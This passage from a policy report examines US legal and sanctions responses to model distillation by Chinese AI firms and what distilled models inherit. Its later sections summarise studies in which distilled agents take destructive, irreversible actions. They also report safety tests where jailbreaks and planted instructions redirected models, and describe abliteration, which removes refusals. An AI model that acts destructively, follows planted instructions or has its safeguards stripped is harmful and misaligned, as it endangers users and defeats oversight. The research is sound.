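A court order against US sales can change the calculation because the developer doesn't have to collect any money. Suppose the company with some US customers expects to earn $100 million in profit from them during the period a ban would cover, and the developer has a 40% chance of winning the ban once it has identified the company. The ban adds 0.5 × 0.4 × $100 million, or $20 million, to the company's expected loss, which rises from $13.5 million to $33.5 million and makes distillation unprofitable. A company that releases its weights for free and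 earns its income in China has no US profit to lose.

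## Sanctions, export lists and information sharing

A government can penalize a distiller by forbidding suppliers, banks and customers to deal with it, without serving papers, winning a judgment or finding assets to seize. It also needs less proof than a private plaintiff. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that nobody may supply with controlled US technology without a license. According to Just Security, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens national security or foreign policy to add it to the list. The US government has had this power throughout the dispute but has barely used it against distillers.

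### How H.R. 8283 defines an attack

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It would require officials to identify distillers and would let them impose penalties. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

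- get around an access control, an identity check or a country block
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- break terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to develop or train another model

The condition about terms makes a developer's own contract the test for a federal sanction. A startup in Paris that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a rival chatbot on the answers has deceived nobody. But if the terms ban such training, it has carried out an extraction attack under the bill. The bill's penalties apply to "entities of concern", which are mostly companies in China or Russia or under their direction. The term also covers any foreign company that attempts an extraction attack, so the Paris startup could appear on the same public list as a company that ran 20,000 false accounts. US companies can't be listed, so xAI's admitted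 distillation of OpenAI's models would have no consequences under the bill.

A developer could widen the offense by rewriting its terms. The bill does not require those terms to be enforceable, and it is uncertain whether a court would enforce them. The definition depends on querying the model, so a company that trains only on conversations other people have published would apparently fall outside it.

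The government could infer a distiller's purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any overlap with the development of another model. It would not need the distiller's training records, which private plaintiffs can rarely get from China. These signs fit the campaigns that Anthropic described, but most of them also fit a company that tests its rivals' chatbots while building its own. Coordinated accounts are the strongest evidence, because an honest tester seldom needs them.

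### From assessment to penalties

Within 180 days of enactment, officials would have to determine which entities of concern had carried out extraction attacks and which had run networks of fraudulent accounts. They would also have to identify any foreign agencies that had helped, compare detection methods, and estimate the economic and security damage over the previous two years. A report to Congress would be due 30 days later, with annual updates for three years.

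Officials would publish the attackers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Being listed has no legal effect by itself, though it could deter investors, customers and universities. The bill sets no standard of proof and gives a company no procedure for contesting its listing. It also forbids officials to publish a developer's confidential information without permission, so a company might never see the logs used as evidence against it.

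The interagency committee that manages the Entity List would then have to vote on whether to add attackers and their majority-owned affiliates. Suppliers would need a license to send a listed company anything covered by US export rules, and officials usually review applications with a presumption of denial. The company would lose lawful access to advanced US chips and to much other equipment and software. Listing would not freeze its assets, and it could still sell its models, even to Americans.

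The literal text of the bill requires this vote only for attacks after officials finish the first assessment. The 2025 and 2026 campaigns would not trigger a vote, so the accused companies could avoid one by stopping.

Listed companies can also get around the restrictions. According to Just Security, Chinese companies have rented computing power through intermediaries, used data centers in Southeast Asia, and set up new subsidiaries within weeks of a listing. A Commerce Department rule extends the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries, but when Just Security wrote in March, the department had suspended it until November as part of a trade truce with China.

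The harshest penalty in H.R. 8283 is asset blocking. The President "may" use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze an attacker's property in the United States or held by Americans, and to prohibit all transactions in it. US banks could not process the company's payments, and US cloud providers could not host it. Anyone who willfully violated the order could face up to 20 years in prison. The President does not need H.R. 8283 to do this, because IEEPA already allows blocking once the President declares a national emergency.

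Blocking hurts companies with US customers or investors most. The freeze itself doesn't affect a company with no property in America, but foreign banks that need access to dollars tend to avoid blocked companies too. Blocking would therefore hurt even a company that could safely ignore a US court judgment.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The full House has not voted on it as a separate measure.

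In June the bill's sponsor tried to attach it to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress almost always passes. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) kept the definition and the penalties but moved the assessment and the public list from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The House Rules Committee chose a structured rule for the defense bill, so members could offer only the amendments the committee allowed. The House had passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's.

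The latest text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. Huizenga's amendment would have made the theft bill Division E of the act, but Division E in the December text is a State Department authorization, and none of the nine divisions has the theft bill's name. Individual provisions could still appear elsewhere, such as in Division I, "Other Matters". If Congress does not enact the theft bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

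### Two older intellectual property laws

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a federal crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison if done to benefit a foreign government and up to 10 if done for commercial advantage. The act uses the same definition of a trade secret as private suits, so prosecutors would have the same difficulty with a chatbot's ordinary answers. But prosecutors can also charge an attempt, and in *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the Third Circuit held that they then need not prove that the information really was a trade secret. Messages in which engineers planned to trick a model into printing its hidden reasoning might therefore support a charge even if the trick failed.

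In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under the act for taking confidential files about the company's AI technology. Ding was an insider who copied documents and, unlike most of the accused distillers, he lived where US police could arrest him.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, uses sanctions instead of prosecution. It covers foreign companies that knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of US trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. The President must name these companies and impose at least five penalties from a list that includes asset blocking, placement on the Entity List and limits on bank loans, unless waiving them serves the national interest. Because the act covers those who benefit, it could apply to a company that bought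 a model's answers collected through someone else's accounts. But officials would first have to treat the answers as trade secrets. Just Security calls that a novel question and favors using national security powers, which do not require the answers to be trade secrets.

Sokhansanj objects to using either law for a different reason. If the government defines distillation as trade secret theft to punish Chinese companies, private plaintiffs may cite the same definition against ordinary competitors. A sanctions order does not bind a judge in a private suit, but the defendant would have to explain why the government was wrong.

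### What Washington has actually done

On 23 April the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation signed by Kratsios. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists the memorandum's four commitments. The administration would tell US companies what it knows about attackers, help companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum imposes no penalty. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

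In October Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open models depend on. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of what US companies spend. This is a politician's estimate, not a measurement, but it explains why the sponsors expect distillation to continue. The guidance would not directly penalize distillers, but it would help developers identify them. Identification matters more for sanctions than for lawsuits, because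 a government can penalize a company whose assets no court can reach.

In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). As of mid-October, the government had still not listed any company over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

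Lack of evidence does not explain this restraint. In November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule included no claim that any diversion had occurred. The government could probably list an accused distiller on evidence at least as strong as that.

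The strongest measure in force is a rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced US chips remotely, for example by renting them in another country (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

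| Measure | What it does to a company | Use against distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | Damages its reputation | Moonshot in July, six companies in September |
| Entity List | Cuts off controlled US technology | None as of mid-October |
| Asset blocking | Freezes US property and bans dealings with Americans | No known use |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | At least five penalties, which can include both of the above | No known use |
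| Economic Espionage Act | Exposes people and companies to prosecution | No announced charges |
| Remote chip rule | Cuts off rented US chips | Applies whether or not a company distills |

The chip rule may hurt Moonshot badly without giving it any reason to stop distilling. A penalty deters a company only if the company can avoid it by behaving differently. Let p₁ be the chance that a company suffers the penalty if it distills, p₀ the chance if it doesn't, C the cost of the penalty and G the gain from distillation. The company will stop only if (p₁ − p₀) × C is greater than G. Suppose the penalty would cost $200 million and distillation saves $30 million. If the chance of the penalty is 30% for distillers and zero for everyone else, distilling adds $60 million to the company's expected costs, so it stops. If the chance is 25% for Chinese AI companies that don't distill, distilling adds only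 $10 million, so the company continues. It may even distill more, because a teacher model's answers partly replace the computing it has lost.

Zhipu's experience supports this doubt. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. In September 2026, US security agencies named the company, now also called Z.AI, among the six they accused of distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that in the same month NIST found Zhipu's newest model to be the most capable at cyberattacks of any open-weight model so far. Zhipu might have done better without the restrictions, but the listing did not stop it from building a leading model.

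### Why developers share so little about attackers

A distiller that loses its accounts with one developer can move to another, often with the same payment methods and network addresses. Suppose it queries three developers at once, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing within a week. If they immediately share what they find, each developer's chance of being able to act that week rises from 50% to 87.5%.

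The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already gives companies a place to share such information. But Just Security cites an April report by Bloomberg that members share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. When competitors exchange information about customers and then turn away the same ones, it can look like a boycott. A court would probably weigh the benefits against the harm to competition and accept a narrow exchange of attackers' technical traces. Company lawyers still tend to be cautious because a mistake could lead to expensive lawsuits.

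Cybersecurity companies had the same problem. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security writer works, has asked the agencies for a similar statement on distillation, to be followed by a statute.

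In June Representative Bob Latta proposed such a statute as an amendment to the defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let companies exchange information in good faith, exclusively to reduce certain AI security risks. These include "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distill" a model, but only if it could lead to serious harm, such as help with weapons, or if it benefits a covered nation such as China. Developers that shared information about an ordinary French or American distiller would get no protection.

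A company using the exemption would need internal controls on how it used the information, and would have to prove its good faith if sued. The exemption would not cover price-fixing or boycotts, so each developer would have to decide for itself whether to close an account. Latta's text would also let developers agree to delay or limit a model's release for security reasons if they notified the Justice Department and the FTC first. That provision poses a greater risk to competition than any measure needed to catch distillers. Sharing information about false accounts has wide support, and Sokhansanj, who is skeptical of most other measures, favors a targeted safe harbor.

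### American companies that use Chinese models

Sanctions on Chinese developers would also affect their American users. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a House investigation that found Airbnb running customized versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models on computers in the United States. One assistant built this way handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The investigators found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had contracted with or paid any Chinese developer.

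Putting Alibaba on the Entity List would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen, because the list restricts what companies send to Alibaba. Blocking Alibaba's assets would be riskier for Airbnb. According to Just Security, it would probably raise hard questions for companies that built products on freely licensed Chinese models. Airbnb could argue that it makes no payment and that a published file is free for anyone to use. It could also point out that IEEPA does not let the President ban imports of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

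A company that pays for a Chinese model would have a weaker defense, and more companies may soon have to pay. The House Homeland Security Committee found that new licenses for these models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Blocking sanctions would end those payments, and the users might have to replace the model, which the committee says can take months. Cloud providers would have to check whether their customers belonged to blocked companies. Just Security therefore recommends general licenses that let harmless uses continue, and time to wind down contracts.

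The committee's chairmen argue instead that waiting will make Chinese models more expensive to remove, and compare them with the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. Their report recommends an American open-weight program and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A procurement ban would reduce American dependence on distilled models, but a Chinese company that earns its income elsewhere could ignore it.

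### Phased penalties, narrower rules or restraint

A Just Security article proposes penalties that increase in phases, with clear conditions for lifting them. The government would start by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety. Next, a new IEEPA order would bar US cloud providers from supplying them with computing power for training, and would block the assets of individual researchers and account sellers. The government would impose full blocking sanctions on the companies only if they continued distilling. A company could escape penalties by stopping, which addresses the main weakness of the chip rules. However, the plan works only if companies believe the penalties would be lifted, and a company that expects to stay under chip restrictions whatever it does has little reason to believe that.

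Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but would narrow it. The Center for Data Innovation's proposal would base the offense on account fraud, require a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, and protect open-source development, academic research and security testing. It would also require the government to explain how its own AI development complies with the same rules. The Defense Department wants models without usage limits that get in the way of lawful military work, and may be tempted to train around a commercial model's refusals. Maldonado's changes would spare the honest startup in Paris and make a wrong accusation easier to challenge. They would barely weaken deterrence, because the campaigns in dispute all involve alleged fraud.

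Sokhansanj accepts prosecution and sanctions for unlawful access but wants restraint on anything broader until researchers have measured what distillation contributes. He doubts that sanctions would stop distillation, though they may serve as punishment or a foreign policy tool.

Beijing denies the accusations and has promised countermeasures if Washington penalizes Chinese companies. According to Just Security, the most damaging response would be restricting exports of critical minerals, because the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. The administration's decision in June suggests that this threat already works.

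Just Security and Sokhansanj both want better evidence about distillation but disagree about what to do in the meantime. Just Security concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer, and values the bill's assessment partly because it would establish this. Sanctions would risk a minerals dispute and disrupt American companies for almost no benefit if distillation contributes little, but if it contributes a great deal, a year of study could let Chinese developers copy another generation of US models. Sokhansanj suggests that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should test whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether open models already offer the same help.

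## What a distilled model gains, and whether it loses the safeguards

No public study answers all of Sokhansanj's questions. Researchers have used small models to measure how much ability passes from teacher to student and which other traits pass with it, and government institutes have tested several of the Chinese models in the dispute. This evidence suggests that distillation gives followers a limited boost and that weak safeguards have several causes.

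### How much ability the student gains

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers mostly copied its style. People rated the models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, because distillers collect worked reasoning as well as finished answers and start with much stronger student models.

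*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B, gains from training on step-by-step solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model solved less than 1% before any of this training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the frontier models' reasoning. Part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, because the starting score was so low. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the reasoning helped much less. The model solved 12% to 16% after training on it, compared with 11% after training on final answers alone.

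Larger student models can learn more from the teacher. In 2025 DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

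| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model kept most of R1's ability in mathematics and somewhat less of its ability in science. The smallest still did well on MATH but scored only about nine points above random guessing on GPQA, so MATH scores alone would overstate how well distillation works. DeepSeek could train the students on R1's full reasoning. US companies hide their models' reasoning, so an unauthorized distiller would probably gain less from the same number of answers.

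Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a developer who trains on a stronger model's outputs can reach similar broad ability with several times less computing, though it calls the evidence patchy. For example, Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other techniques too, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

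Even a sixfold saving would not make up for Chinese companies' shortage of computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing and distillation makes it four times as efficient, it can do what the leader could do with 40% of its own computing.

### Nathan Lambert's assessment

Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, answered Anthropic's February accusations in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on his site, Interconnects. He thinks DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were too few to have more than a negligible effect. MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to improve their post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model that already knows language to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Olmo 3's example answers for this stage came to 20 billion tokens. Lambert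 considers a set ten times larger reasonable, and 200 billion tokens is within the range he estimated for the two companies.

Lambert still doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, so using them well takes skill. He compares distillation to buying computing power, because a company that can't get enough chips to generate its own training data can pay to use another company's model instead.

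He is more skeptical in a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. There he argues that distilled answers mostly help a developer get started in a new area, such as advanced physics. The developer then has to filter data and run large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers therefore can't replace most of the computing. Distillation contributes less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability.

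Lambert also disagrees with CNAS about using a frontier model to grade a student model's attempts. He says such grading is messy, gives no big improvement, and would be unaffordable with a model as expensive as Fable. He adds that Fable probably came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3, contrary to the White House's claim, but he too offers no evidence from inside Moonshot.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that frontier models' outputs are an excellent way to get a model started on reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert and Beren both know the work firsthand, but Lambert also depends on synthetic data to build open models, and so has reason to defend the practice.

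### How much faster followers catch up

The official claims vary in strength. The NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and Anthropic says their advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation*, the White House claimed only that the copies perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost, without fully replicating the originals, in its April memo. None of these claims included a measurement of the time saved.

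Sokhansanj argues from Anthropic's own figures that if the number of queries determined progress, MiniMax should be far ahead of DeepSeek. MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges with Claude, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. The argument weakens the claim that distillation explains most of a follower's strength, but Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects on its own service. DeepSeek may have relied more on other teachers, and OpenAI accuses it of doing so. A few well-chosen answers may also be more useful than many repetitive ones.

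Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability.

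The gap in hacking skill between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

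These figures do not show how much of the catching up is due to distillation, because researchers can observe only the gap that exists with it. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind. If they would have been ten months behind without distillation, it saves them three months, but if they would have been seven and a half months behind, it saves them two weeks.

According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from post-training, which more than doubled the model's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Any distillation would happen during post-training, but so would Z.ai's own reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

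Distillation may help a follower get close to the leader but not overtake it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs, according to AsiaOne. But Lambert points out that student models sometimes outperform their teachers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus.

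### Which traits pass from teacher to student

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports the White House's stronger allegation that distillers can deliberately strip out security protocols, but neither Anthropic nor the White House offers experimental evidence.

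Refusals will probably not pass to the student. A distiller that wants coding skill sends coding questions, which the teacher answers, so the training data contains few refusals. The distiller can also delete any refusals it collects.

However, a student model can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as liking owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers acquired the same preference. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. A Chinese company that distills Claude starts from a different base model, so the effect should be weaker.

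Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether unsafe habits pass in the same way. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when it had milder options, then had it carry out harmless tasks. They removed every record that contained words such as "delete", "wipe" or "purge". A student trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs.

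Dang and colleagues also distilled a teacher that had learned only reversible actions, and found that some of that increase came from distillation in general and not from the teacher's habit. When the agents could investigate before acting, this general effect disappeared but the habit remained, and 33.9% of the student's attempts ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Average rates of destructive choices also rose when the teacher was a Llama model and the student a Qwen model, which is closer to what an unauthorized distiller does.

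Refusals seem to behave differently from such habits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers instructed a teacher to be evil and had it produce only numbers. As they trained students on more of these numbers, the share of unsafe answers to 300 prompts rose from 2.0% to 33.7%. Yet the students remained about as likely to begin their replies to harmful requests with a refusal such as "Sorry".

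Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on refusals in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained two teachers to refuse any request containing certain trigger words, which the teachers did at least 99% of the time. They then distilled each teacher into students using either numbers or answers to ordinary instructions. Students trained on the teacher's text refused about 1% of triggered requests on average. Students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities for ordinary answers refused 57.5% on average, and up to 85.5%.

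Knowledge did transfer through text. When the teacher had trained on GPQA questions, students trained on its ordinary answers raised their average score on a GPQA test from 26.3% to 31.1%. A distiller that gets only text from an API would therefore tend to get the teacher's skills without this kind of refusal. This supports Anthropic's claim, but the models were tiny by current standards, and refusing when a trigger word appears is different from recognizing a dangerous request.

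A follower that wants safeguards in its own model can also distill refusals on purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that had been pushed to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The student learned the safety behavior but did not become overcautious when tested on 805 harmless instructions.

### Safety tests of the Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. In a simulated environment, agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely, on average, than agents running on the US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof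 that "American AI dominates", so the evaluation had a political purpose, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked for a working attack on software with no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than US ones.

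The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026). K3 was much less capable than the best US models. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the leading models did so for 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That is possible, because US developers restrict this kind of help in their public models, which would make it hard for a distiller to collect. But Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on hacking.

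CAISI's comparisons were not designed to isolate the effect of distillation. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, so it tested only the refusals built into the model. It tested the safeguards of US models as the public gets them, with the developers' additional filters turned on. This fairly compares what someone trying to misuse each model would face, but part of the gap comes from those filters.

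### Why the safeguards are weak

Some safeguards are weak in the student model because it never received them. The experiments suggest this happens with refusals. It certainly happens with filters, monitoring and account bans, because these operate outside the teacher model and the student cannot learn them from the teacher's answers.

A follower may also choose not to add its own safeguards. Chinese developers do train restrictions into their models when they want to. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when answering in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. CAISI reported no tests of safeguards against misuse in that evaluation. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Followers can add protection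 against misuse too. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai says it screens risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitors the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks.

Looser safeguards sometimes have a legitimate use. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after US models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

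Finally, anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after its release. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI says its results for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested prompts and did not alter the weights. Z.ai admits it can't control how people change or use GLM-5.3 after downloading it. UK AISI says users can often easily reverse refusal training in open-weight models, and its statement isn't limited to distilled models.

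### The comparison nobody has made

To find out whether distillation itself makes models less safe, researchers would need to compare open models of equal ability, some trained on a rival's outputs and some not, under the same conditions and without outside filters. The evaluations of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not do this. Such a comparison would be difficult because most developers now train on some AI-generated data and few disclose all of its sources. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distillation usually check whether the student keeps the teacher's skills, not its safety characteristics.

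Even if open models built without distilling a rival's model proved as easy to misuse as distilled ones, distillation would still do harm by making dangerous abilities available sooner. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. If distillation had shortened that gap from six months to four, defenders would have lost a third of their time to prepare.

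## How legal protection changes what developers spend on safety

Distillation may also affect how much the developers of the original models spend on safety. They pay for researchers, computing for tests, and the filters that run alongside a model, and they may delay a release to test it. Delay can cost more than everything else because it uses up lead time, the months during which no rival offers a model as good. Stronger legal protection against distillation would give developers more money, but it could also make each month of testing more expensive.

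### Reasons to expect more spending, and less

The simplest argument for protection is that a developer losing customers to cheap imitations has less money for everything, including safety. According to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the US think tank IAPS, distillation could weaken the commercial incentive to invest in frontier AI, and distillers avoid the research, computing and safety costs that the original developer paid.

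However, developers do not have to spend extra income on safety. CNAS observes that the developers' corporate strategies depend on having more capable models than their competitors. If a developer consistently spends 5% of its income on safety, an extra $100 million adds $5 million for safety work and $95 million for other things, mostly faster progress. Safety spending rises, but so does the number of new abilities that need testing.

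How much income developers lose to distillation is also unclear. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), copying a model's visible behavior works badly on long tasks, so a student model can come close to its teacher's benchmark scores but be worse at recovering from mistakes. Customers who need an agent to work for hours may therefore stay with the original model. But investors mostly see the benchmarks, so a developer might find it harder to raise money even if few customers leave.

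Customers also tend to stay with a model they know how to use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that builds an application on one developer's model and learns to adapt that model more cheaply over time. This makes the company less likely to switch when a rival appears, unless it can reuse what it learned. A distilled model that behaves like its teacher would probably make that reuse easier.

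Protection could also slow followers and so reduce the pressure to rush. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models faster "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures". Governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports H.R. 8283, the House bill on model theft, on the similar ground that a wider lead would give US companies time to slow down and test more thoroughly. The bill would not require them to use the time that way.

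Safeguards are also worth more if no one releases a copy of the model without them. Suppose a developer builds an expensive filter to stop its model from helping with biological weapons, and four months later a distiller releases an equally capable model with no filter. The filter has then delayed a determined attacker by only four months, and the developer may decide that building the next filter isn't worth the cost.

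The incentive is different when the harm falls on customers. A bank that wants an agent to resist malicious instructions may pay more for the original model because the distilled version is less secure. Distillation could then push a developer to compete on safety, which is harder to copy than capabilities. This only works for failures that buyers notice and will pay to avoid, and a bank does not pay extra for safeguards that protect the public from a pandemic.

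Another drawback of protection is that it increases the reward for reaching a new level of ability first, because the winner keeps its advantage for longer. Frontier developers that expect to hold a market for a year will race harder than those that expect to hold it for four months.

If protection is weak, a developer might instead sell a model only to customers it has checked, or use it only in-house. This would reduce both misuse and distillation, but it would also reduce the developer's income and let fewer outsiders examine the model. Accidents could still happen inside the company, where the model would still be running.

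### Who benefits from a developer's safety work

Recent economic work on safety spending hasn't dealt directly with distillation, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) explains why a developer may spend too little on safety even without distillers. In Tsoy's model, one developer sells AI access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each company over a fee. The companies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

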